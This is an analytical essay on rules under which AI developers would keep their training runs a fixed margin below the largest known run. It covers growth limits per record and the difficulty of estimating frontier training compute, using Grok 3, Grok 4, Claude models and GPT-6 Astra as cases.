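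In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates restraint that one actor can practice alone from restraint that several practice together. A single developer can follow a margin rule without anyone's agreement, which is the rule's main attraction. The weakness, according to Carlsmith, is that actors who keep racing still pose the risk the cautious actor wanted to avoid. A developer that follows the rule alone does nothing directly to slow the growth of the largest run. It can only hope that a leader with fewer close rivals will feel less need to hurry. OpenAI's chief scientist took a similar view in a September 2026 essay, writing that the company would withhold further scaling on its own as needed but that "broader interventions are required".

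Carlsmith is more hopeful about cooperation than Amodei's 2024 comparison with the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligent AI, with a 50% chance of human extinction if the first country builds it, 60% if the second does, and 10% if neither rushes. If one country is going to rush, the other has reason to rush too. But if one holds back, the other's gains from rushing may not be worth an extra 40 percentage points of risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

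A margin rule suits a stag hunt in one respect, because each adopter refrains from scaling up as long as everyone else does. But it responds weakly to a breach. If one developer trains a run three times larger than the record, every other developer's ceiling triples, and nothing in the rule brings L down again. Carlsmith also warns that some actors may not believe in the risk and will rush whatever the others do. Even one such developer would keep raising the ceiling, so the rule would only delay adopters' larger runs instead of capping them.

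### Limiting each new record to a multiple of the last

A margin restricts followers but not the leader. One variant restricts the leader by forbidding any run larger than f times the previous record. OpenAI has raised similar ideas about slowing growth at the frontier. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two co-founders, proposed as one option a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new international organization.

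OpenAI's wording in both cases refers to a rate, and the time unit matters. Under a limit of f = 2 per record, the largest run can grow 16-fold in a year if developers set a new record every quarter, because it can double four times. That is more than three times the present pace, and four developers that each set one record a year are enough to reach it. The table gives the yearly growth if developers set records as often as a minimum interval allows.

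| Minimum interval between records | f = 1.5 | f = 2 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.1x a year | 16x a year | 256x a year |
| 6 months | 2.3x a year | 4x a year | 16x a year |
| 12 months | 1.5x a year | 2x a year | 4x a year |

A limit of 1.5 times the previous record, with a new record every quarter, reproduces the present trend of about fivefold growth a year. To hold growth to a factor of G per year under a limit of f, the interval between records must be ln f / ln G years. For f = 2 and G = 5, that is 5.2 months, the current doubling time.

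Without an interval, one developer could reach any run size by itself. Starting from a record of L, it could train runs of 2L and 4L only to make a run of 8L legal. The two extra runs would use 6L in total, three-quarters of the compute of the 8L run. For f = 2, the extra runs together always use less compute than the final run, however many there are. If the rule lets the developer continue training the same model at each step, it needs no extra compute.

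An interval could make companies race for each new allowance if only the first developer to act may use it. A regulator could avoid this by using Kumar and Manning's fixed reading date and allowing every developer to go up to f times the record at the start of the period.

The question of units came up again in 2026, in the debate over an open letter that called for pacing AI development. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a commentator who liked the idea of a speed limit but had "no idea" how to impose one or measure the speed. The best argument for basing a limit on training compute is that it has an obvious unit. A limit could also use a measure of capability, such as Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, which has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But a developer could not know before training whether a run would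 break that limit.

Zvi also quotes Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter and says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Someone with that aim might limit compute growth to a rate well above the present one, such as tenfold a year, so that the limit took effect only if growth sped up.

Limiting how fast the leaders' runs grow would also lengthen the delay for any follower with a margin rule. If the largest run could only double in size each year, a follower with k = 4 would be two years behind instead of ten months.

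### If compute growth slows or speeds up

The delay would lengthen in the same way if growth slowed for economic reasons. At threefold growth a year, the delay is 15 months for k = 4 and 25 months for k = 10. At 2.5-fold growth, the delays are 18 and 30 months.

There is evidence that growth in training runs will slow at some point. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, and the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Training runs have grown faster than either, which can continue only while developers lengthen their runs or devote a larger share of the world's chips to them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the top labs still have room to expand their share of compute, but that they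 may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

Epoch AI estimated in its article on lead times that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. In 2025 it thought labs might keep training runs growing fivefold for another one or two years by giving them a larger share of their chips. But in its November 2026 dashboard it expected present trends to last until 2030, so the date of any slowdown is uncertain.

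A developer that picked k = 4 to stay about ten months behind would be a year and a half behind if growth fell to 2.5-fold a year. To restore the ten months, it would have to lower k to about 2.2, and critics would reasonably ask whether it was adjusting its promise or abandoning it. If the record instead grew tenfold a year, k = 4 would give a delay of only seven months, just when a cautious developer would most want time to study the models ahead of it.

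A developer that cares mainly about the delay could promise never to train a run larger than the largest one known ten months earlier. While growth is smooth and fivefold, this is almost the same as k = 4. But after a sudden jump in the record, the developer would wait ten months before its ceiling moved. If every developer made this promise, they could all train runs as large as the existing record, instead of a quarter of it. If growth stopped, the developer could match the record after ten months, whereas under k = 4 its runs could be at most a quarter of the record's size for as long as that record stood.

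## Estimating the largest run, and the Grok 3 claim

A margin rule needs a figure for the largest known run, but the companies that set records rarely publish one. Epoch AI's database gives training compute for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models. For the biggest models, the figure is usually an estimate from partial information, such as reports about a company's chips, remarks by its executives, or the model's test scores.

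### Estimates from published details

When a developer publishes the details of a run, outsiders can estimate its compute well. Meta reported that its Llama 2 70B took 1,720,320 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) on Nvidia A100s. At 40% of the A100's peak speed, that comes to 7.7e23 FLOP. Multiplying six by the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4e23. The two estimates agree to within 9%, though they share almost no inputs.

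Without such details, each calculation has its own weaknesses. Estimating compute from chip count and training time requires a utilization figure, which Epoch AI's database records for only about 2% of models. Assuming 50% utilization instead of 30% raises the estimate by a factor of 1.7. The result also depends on the number format, because recent Nvidia chips perform roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts all operations equally regardless of precision. Two equally long runs on identical clusters could therefore differ twofold in FLOP.

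Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design because this avoids guessing at hardware utilization. But companies often keep the number of parameters and tokens secret, and using a published parameter count can still give the wrong answer. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so if one-eighth are active, counting all of them overstates the compute eightfold. Some developers also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two.

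Epoch AI grades its confidence in each estimate in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Its guide gives GPT-4, once the largest known run, as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

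### Estimates from benchmark scores

If a company reveals almost nothing about a training run, the model's benchmark scores may be the best remaining evidence of how much compute it used. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. For a model with unknown training compute, it finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. To allow for progress in algorithms, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

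Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known training compute and estimating that compute from their scores. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was only 13% too high, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, against a true figure of 1.0e24. Five of Epoch AI's seven listed estimates were too high.

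The S-shaped curves add to the trouble because they flatten near a perfect score, where small differences in score imply large differences in compute. On a standard logistic curve, moving from 98% to 99% implies a step in the logarithm of compute about 18 times as large as moving from 50% to 51%. Taking the median limits the error from any one benchmark, but only if scores on most of the others are still far from perfect.

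A compute rule that outsiders enforce with this method is partly a capability rule. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a much larger model, so a follower that trained as efficiently could stay below its ceiling and still appear to have broken its promise. The same error in estimating the largest run would loosen the rule. If a rival found a better training technique and its scores rose, the estimate of L would rise too, and followers could use more actual FLOP although nobody had trained a larger model. If outsiders inferred both L and the follower's compute from scores, the rule would only require a gap in scores, expressed in FLOP.

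Reasoning models make training compute harder to estimate from benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new techniques for the later stages of training let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks while very likely using less training compute, so its scores would have made it look like the larger run. Epoch AI does not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, and its list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

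### What xAI said about Grok 3

At the start of 2025, the largest known training run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, which Epoch AI had estimated at 5.0e25 FLOP from benchmark scores and what was known about Google's hardware. On 17 February, xAI launched Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 1e26 FLOP.

Before the launch, Musk wrote on X that pre-training was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". He did not say how many chips xAI had used. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had trained the model on Colossus, its Memphis cluster, which then had about 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

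The multiple grew at the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that xAI researchers put Grok 3 at 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2. But Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, applies the same two numbers to the hardware, reporting that Colossus was said to be ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer and that Musk thought the real value could be closer to 15. A machine 15 times as powerful does 15 times as many operations only if it runs for the same length of time.

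xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company's own post two days after the launch, says that xAI trained the model with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". That is a different baseline from Grok 2, and the post does not name the models. It gives no FLOP total and no GPU-hours.

Reports also differ on the number of chips. Buntz's headline credits Grok 3's quality partly to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) confirms that Colossus had reached that size by March 2025, with hardware worth $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. But xAI wrote in February that it was preparing to train "even larger models" on the 200,000-GPU cluster, which suggests most of Grok 3's pre-training took place on the original 100,000.

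Buntz adds that Grok 3 "reportedly" took around 200 million GPU-hours, but doesn't say who reported it. That would be 100,000 chips running for 83 days. Epoch AI puts a chip's peak speed at 9.89e14 FLOP per second, so 200 million hours at 30 to 50% utilization gives 2.1e26 to 3.6e26 FLOP. A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B gives a similar result. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours on that run, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8e25 FLOP. At the same rate, 200 million hours would yield about 2.5e26 FLOP.

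The table converts each claim to FLOP, using Epoch AI's estimates for the older models, and shows the ceiling each claim would set for a developer with a margin factor of 10.

| Basis for Grok 3's size | Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times GPT-4 (2.1e25) | 2.1e26 | 2.1e25 |
| 200 million GPU-hours at 30–50% utilization | 2.1e26 to 3.6e26 | 2.1e25 to 3.6e25 |
| 10 times Grok 2 (3.0e25) | 3.0e26 | 3.0e25 |
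| 15 times Grok 2 | 4.5e26 | 4.5e25 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6e26 | 4.6e25 |
| 10 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0e25) | 5.0e26 | 5.0e25 |

The estimate in every row is at least four times the old record. If xAI's statements are even roughly true, Grok 3 was much larger than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but the highest estimate of its size is about 2.4 times the lowest.

### How firm the 4.6e26 figure is

Epoch AI says it based its estimates for Grok 2 and Grok 3 on training time, available hardware, and published materials and statements from xAI and Musk. Its figure for Grok 3 is within 3% of 15 times its figure for Grok 2, though it may have calculated the Grok 3 figure from hardware and training time rather than by multiplying. The multiplication is a weak check either way, because the Grok 2 figure also depends on xAI's statements.

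Epoch AI rates both estimates "high-precision", the same grade it gives Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameter count and amount of training data Meta published. The grade does not mean anyone outside xAI has confirmed the inputs. Epoch AI was more guarded about Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, writing that its estimates relied largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". The Grok 4 estimates build on the details of Grok 3, so an error in the Grok 3 record would carry over to Grok 4.

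The hardware puts an upper limit on the claim. SiliconANGLE dates the launch of Colossus to September 2024, and Musk announced the end of pre-training around the start of January. In four months, 100,000 H100s at peak speed would perform about 1.0e27 operations. Reaching 4.6e26 would take 45% utilization, which is within the usual range, but only if every chip worked on Grok 3 from the start. Reaching 3.0e26 at the same utilization would take only 78 days. The size of the cluster could therefore be enough to detect a very large exaggeration, but not one of 50%. A follower worried about an overstated record needs to know the least compute xAI could have used, and a chip count cannot provide that because some chips may have been idle or doing other work.

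Only xAI knows how many chips it used for the run, for how long, at what utilization and in which number format. It is also unclear which stages of training its claims cover. Musk's post was about pre-training, while Epoch AI's database counts both pre-training and fine-tuning as training compute. xAI wrote in its own post that it had also used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage, "at an unprecedented scale", and that the models were still in training. The total compute may therefore have kept rising after Grok 3 was recognized as the largest known run.

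Outsiders quickly challenged xAI's benchmark results. Buntz describes a Reddit discussion in which users noted that some comparisons relied on older or incomplete data about competitors. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark, but nobody outside xAI could check how much compute the training took by repeating a run of this size.

Grok 3 may have held the record for only a few days, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month. Epoch AI's list of large models lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that works out to between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP. The low end is about twice the listed figure, and the high end is above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. *Power & grid demand*, a third-party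 dashboard that credits Epoch AI's database, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4.0e26 and Grok 3 at about 3.2e26. If the dashboard reproduces the database correctly, Epoch AI has since cut its Grok 3 estimate by almost a third and now estimates that GPT-4.5 used more compute.

### What one announcement did to a follower's limit

Before the launch, a developer with k = 10 had a ceiling of 5.0e24 FLOP. If it accepted Epoch AI's figure, a few sentences by a rival company about its own product raised that ceiling ninefold, to 4.6e25 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used to train GPT-4 and nearly as much as was used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

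If the true figure was 3.0e26, a developer that trained up to the new ceiling would use 6.5 times less compute than the record run, instead of 10 times less. If it was 2.1e26, the factor would be 4.6. In that case, setting k = 2 would put the ceiling at 2.3e26, above the true record, so a developer that thought it was keeping to half the record could train the largest model in the world.

Overstating the size of the largest run loosens the limit for every developer that follows the rule. Companies have reasons to make their runs sound large, since size impresses customers, investors and recruits. The developers following the rule would be best placed to demand proof, but accepting the claim would let them train larger models.

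### The chance that an estimated margin is not real

Suppose a developer knows its own compute exactly and an estimate puts the largest run at four times that. The probability that the developer isn't trailing at all depends on how the estimate's errors are distributed and on what one believed beforehand.

A convenient assumption is that errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve centered on zero, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the truth as half of it. A flat prior adds that, before seeing the estimate, one considered every size equally likely on a logarithmic scale. If R is the estimated gap and σ is the standard deviation of the log error, the chance that the true gap is smaller than x is

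Φ( ln(x / R) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For the benchmark method, σ has to be derived from the average error, a factor of 2.2. If that is an average of log errors, σ is ln 2.2 divided by 0.80 (the average absolute deviation of a bell curve with σ = 1), or about 0.99. There is then an 8% chance that an estimated fourfold gap is no gap and a 24% chance that it is less than twofold. But 2.2 is the plain average of the error factors in the seven tests Epoch AI lists. On that reading, σ is about 0.81, which also fits the upper end of Epoch AI's interval better, and the chances fall to 4% and 20%.

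The next table applies the same formula to Epoch AI's confidence grades, treating each band as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution.

| Evidence for the largest run | Chance that an estimated fourfold gap is no gap | Chance that it is under twofold |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident" (within 3x) | 2% | 15% |
| Benchmark scores (2.2x average error) | 4–8% | 20–24% |
| "Likely" (within 10x) | 16% | 31% |
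| "Speculative" (within 31x) | 25% | 37% |

Outsiders who check a developer's promise face more uncertainty, because they usually have to estimate the developer's compute as well as the record. If both estimates come from benchmark scores and their errors are independent, the chance that an estimated fourfold gap does not exist rises to between 11% and 16%. A larger margin makes this error much less likely. If the estimated gap is tenfold and only the record is uncertain, the chance of no gap is 1% or less under the benchmark method.

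These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the flat prior doesn't account for how a run comes to be listed as the largest. Suppose five labs each train a model with exactly 1e26 FLOP, and outsiders estimate each one independently from benchmark scores. There is a 97% chance that at least one estimate is too high. The highest estimate becomes the record, and on average it will be around 2.6e26 to 3.2e26, depending on σ. A follower with k = 4 would then use only 1.3 to 1.6 times less compute than the real leaders. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

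The bias is small when one run is far ahead of the rest, as Grok 3 was if GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP. It is larger when several runs are close in size, as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are in the hardware estimates. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that runs close to the record will be common.

Comparing more models would not reduce errors that affect every estimate in the same direction. For example, Epoch AI declined to infer the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model came out later than the others. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so the method would probably have overstated its compute. The same would be true of any recent model.

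### Claude Opus 4 against Grok 3

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, shows how hard it would be for outsiders to check a numerical margin. Epoch AI estimated its training compute through a chain of inferences, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch thinks that model took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, partly because Amodei said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version, that Opus 4 is larger still, and that Opus 4 could be comparable to Grok 3 or GPT-4.5. It concludes that Opus 4 probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, and lists it at 1.5e26.

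The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 and with two lower readings of xAI's claims.

| Size of Grok 3 (FLOP) | Gap if Opus 4 took 2e26 | Gap if it took 1.5e26 | Gap if it took 5e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6e26 | 2.3x | 3.1x | 9.2x |
| 3.0e26 | 1.5x | 2.0x | 6.0x |
| 2.1e26 | 1.1x | 1.4x | 4.2x |

Under every estimate in the table, Opus 4 is smaller than Grok 3, but by less than a factor of ten. Whether it meets a margin between one and ten depends on which estimates one accepts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it meets a margin of k = 2 or k = 4, which a lab might promise in order to stay close behind the leader. Anthropic knows its own figure, so it could rule out much of the table, but it would have to rely on what xAI says about Grok 3 for the rest.

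The date on which the developer checks the record would matter more than any of this. If Anthropic began training Opus 4 before Grok 3 came out, a rule that fixed the ceiling at the start of training would have used Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0e25 as the record. The lowest estimate for Opus 4 equals that record, so Opus 4 would have failed under every margin.

### Guarding against an overstated record

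A developer can protect its margin by assuming that company claims are inflated. With a discount of 2, Grok 3 would have counted as 2.3e26 FLOP, close to the lowest reading of xAI's statements, and the ceiling for k = 10 would have been 2.3e25 FLOP. If the claim was accurate, however, the developer would trail by a factor of 20 and, at fivefold annual growth, wait about five months longer than it intended. Discounting every run is the same as using a larger k, so a discount has a separate effect only if it applies to unsupported claims and not to documented runs such as Llama 3.1 405B.

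Using the lower end of a confidence interval makes the discount depend on the quality of the evidence. If Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 belongs in the tightest band, the lower end is 1.5e26 FLOP. If it belongs in the "Likely" band, the lower end is 4.6e25, which is below the central estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The developer therefore has to compare all runs, old and new, and use the highest lower end. A well-documented run may then set the ceiling even if another run was larger. Before Grok 3, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would have set it if its estimate was "Confident" (a lower end of 1.3e25) and Gemini's was "Likely" (5e24). Weaker evidence also lengthens the delay, since dividing the estimate by 3 adds about eight months and dividing it by 10 adds 17.

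The most cautious course is for a developer to keep the old record until independent evidence supports the new one. That evidence could include satellite images of the data center, like those Epoch AI used to study OpenAI's cluster in Arizona, or records from the company that supplied the computing power. Published model weights would also help. Buntz reports that xAI planned to release Grok 2 openly, which would reveal its parameter count and improve the estimate behind the "10X" claim. But Grok 2's weights wouldn't reveal how long xAI trained Grok 3, and full evidence may never appear. The developer could set a deadline, after which it accepts a reduced version of the claimed figure.

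A simpler way to wait is to measure the margin from the second-largest known run. When xAI announced Grok 3, the second-largest run went from 3.8e25 FLOP (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, tied) to Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0e25. The ceiling for k = 10 would have risen by about a third instead of ninefold, and another claim about Grok 3 could not have raised it further. However, the developer would be further behind the leader than its stated margin suggests, and two exaggerated claims about different models would still defeat the rule.

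A developer has to choose its estimation method before the next claim of a large training run. Otherwise it can pick whichever estimate permits the run it already wants to do. Committing in advance to a named outside source, such as Epoch AI's database, prevents this, although the source's figures may still depend on the record holder's own statements.

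## Undisclosed and unreleased runs

A database such as Epoch AI's can include a run only after the developer has announced the model and outsiders have enough evidence to estimate the run's size. Epoch AI says its counts cover publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate, "a subset of all AI models". A developer with a margin rule therefore trails the largest run that outsiders know about, which may be much smaller than the largest run that exists.

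### What the public record leaves out

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. It credits the total directly to the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. It gives no compute estimate for eight: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. It included these eight because they performed well and their developers had enough hardware. It also found 22 models that are probably below 1e25 FLOP but that it can't confidently rule out.

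The evidence is weakest for the labs a follower would most want to measure. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The list also predates Grok 4 and includes no models from 2026.

Labs keep quiet about their training runs partly because the information helps rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Two weeks later Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and said that labs rarely share this kind of data. But a loss curve doesn't reveal training compute, because better data and algorithms also lower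 the loss.

The curves did reveal unreleased models. Anthropic's chart has three, dated August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic had already described a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that it meant to use only internally. These disclosures show that the best model in a lab can be months ahead of the best one on sale, but they don't show that any of the hidden models set a compute record, because a better model need not come from a larger run.

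An unfinished run could also set the record. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2e25 FLOP and notes that the model is still in training and the estimate is preliminary. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are both larger on the same list, so Behemoth never held the record. But if Meta had announced it before those two came out, it would have passed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0e25, and become the largest known run while still in training. A rule that counts only finished runs would have excluded it until Meta announced that training was over.

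### Grok 4, the last known record

In mid-2026, Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. This is only weak evidence that nobody had trained a larger model in the meantime, because parts of the summary may have been out of date. The summary also listed a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data center, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, but Epoch AI has since ranked Colossus 2 first, with more than twice as many.

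The Grok 4 figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4. That would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 100 days. At the 16-bit peak speed Epoch AI uses for the H100, 246 million hours produce 5e26 FLOP only at 57% utilization. At the more usual 30 to 50%, they produce 2.6e26 to 4.4e26. xAI may have run the chips unusually well or done part of the work in 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, but outsiders can't tell. Epoch AI's estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity were also calculated from the chip-hours, so they aren't an independent check on them.

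Forecasters have had to decide what would count as a new record. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. The organizers use the developer's own statement or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence grade. They will void the question if it turns out that somebody had trained such a model before the question opened.

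A follower could use this procedure because it settles in advance whose figure applies. However, it would let a rival raise the record with a one-sentence claim, as xAI nearly did with Grok 3. It also counts a model only from its publication date, so it never counts a model that a lab keeps internal.

### Estimates for models released in 2026

The New York Times published a later estimate in October 2026. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) reports that the newspaper put GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, at "nearly an octillion" (1e27) calculations. An Italian version of the article, Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), puts Astra at more than fifty million times the 18 quintillion operations used for GPT-1, or at least 9e26. It adds that all the figures are estimates because the big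 AI companies give no details of their training. The GPT-4 figure in the same series, 2.1e25, matches Epoch AI's, so the newspaper may have relied on Epoch AI's data. If the Astra estimate is right, Grok 4 has lost the record to a run a little less than twice as large.

Forum users have made higher estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* considers about 1e27 FLOP reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos. The commenter supposes that one run used 300 megawatts of the 1 to 2 gigawatts that each leading company had for all its computing in late 2025. That would power about 200,000 H100s, which together can perform 4e20 8-bit operations a second. Three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3e27 FLOP.

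The arithmetic is correct, but the share of power, the length of the run and the number format are guesses. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would have done about 6.5e26 operations in the same time, only 30% more than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, and many had taken far less. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification mentioned in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion.

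In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov revised some of the detailed estimates he had published for many of these models. He had guessed 3e26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, but now thought that Anthropic had probably used about 25,000 H100s, half as many as he had assumed, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Together these changes cut the estimate to a quarter. He noted that McCandlish had said "most", which leaves room for larger runs, and thought that the Mythos and Fable models had probably exceeded 1e26. For Fable 5.0 he used a figure of 3e26.

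If Mythos 5 was about the same size, the forum estimate of 1.3e27 was more than four times too high, and a developer that limited its runs to a quarter of that estimate could have trained a model slightly larger than Mythos 5. Nesov's new numbers are also guesses. McCandlish's statement is better evidence, but it is a company's unaudited account of itself, published while people were debating whether to restrain companies like it. It doesn't quantify the exceptions or cover unreleased models.

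### What a fourfold margin would allow

Suppose that in July 2026 a developer wanted to stay a factor of four below the largest run. Based on the last known record, Grok 4 at 5e26 FLOP, its ceiling would have been 1.25e26 FLOP. Based on the forum estimate for Mythos 5, it would have been about 3.3e26. If the developer instead assumed that the record had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run would have been 2.5e27 and the ceiling about 6.3e26, or anywhere from 5e26 to 7.5e26 across Epoch AI's range for the growth rate. The third ceiling is five times the first.

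The next table adds the October estimate for GPT-6 Astra and shows how far below the actual largest run the developer would be if it trained up to each ceiling.

| Figure used for the largest run | Ceiling at k = 4 | Real gap if the largest run is 5e26 | If it is 9e26 | If it is 1.3e27 | If it is 2.5e27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5e26) | 1.25e26 | 4x | 7.2x | 10.4x | 20x |
| GPT-6 Astra (9e26) | 2.25e26 | 2.2x | 4x | 5.8x | 11x |
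| Forum estimate for Mythos 5 (1.3e27) | 3.25e26 | 1.5x | 2.8x | 4x | 7.7x |
| Fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4 (2.5e27) | 6.25e26 | 0.8x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 4x |

The top row shows that the developer trails by more than it promised if rivals have secretly trained larger models. If the real record is 1.3e27, the developer's intended delay of ten months becomes about seventeen and a half, at fivefold annual growth. If the trend has continued unseen for a year, the delay becomes about twenty-two months, because each month of unseen growth adds a month.

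A figure that is too high has the opposite effect. A developer that relied on the trend when Grok 4 was still the largest run could have trained a model 25% larger than any other and described it as trailing by a factor of four. With the forum estimate, it would have trailed by a factor of only 1.5, or about three months.

Overestimating the record harms the rule's purpose more than underestimating it. A developer that trails too far loses money, influence and relevance for its research, but it has kept its promise. A developer that accepts an inflated figure may set the record it promised to stay behind. An outdated record also causes a problem later, because the correction comes all at once. If OpenAI confirmed tomorrow that Astra took 9e26 FLOP, a follower's ceiling would immediately rise 1.8-fold.

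McCandlish's statement means that most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have met a fourfold margin even against the old Grok 4 record, since 1e26 is below a quarter of that record, 1.25e26. According to the same statement, some of them had advanced the frontier of capability.

### Whether the largest runs stopped growing

The public record might have stood still for a year because the largest runs stopped growing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, describes how this could happen. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. OpenAI instead used less pre-training compute than it had for GPT-4.5, which had a disappointing reception.

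One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 would take at least 200,000, and probably more. He said committing around half the company's chips to one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training also made a bigger model less urgent because it offered cheaper gains. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 until 2027.

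OpenAI's loss figures fit this account. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of held-out data, and partway through the series it changed how it splits text into tokens, which affects the scores.

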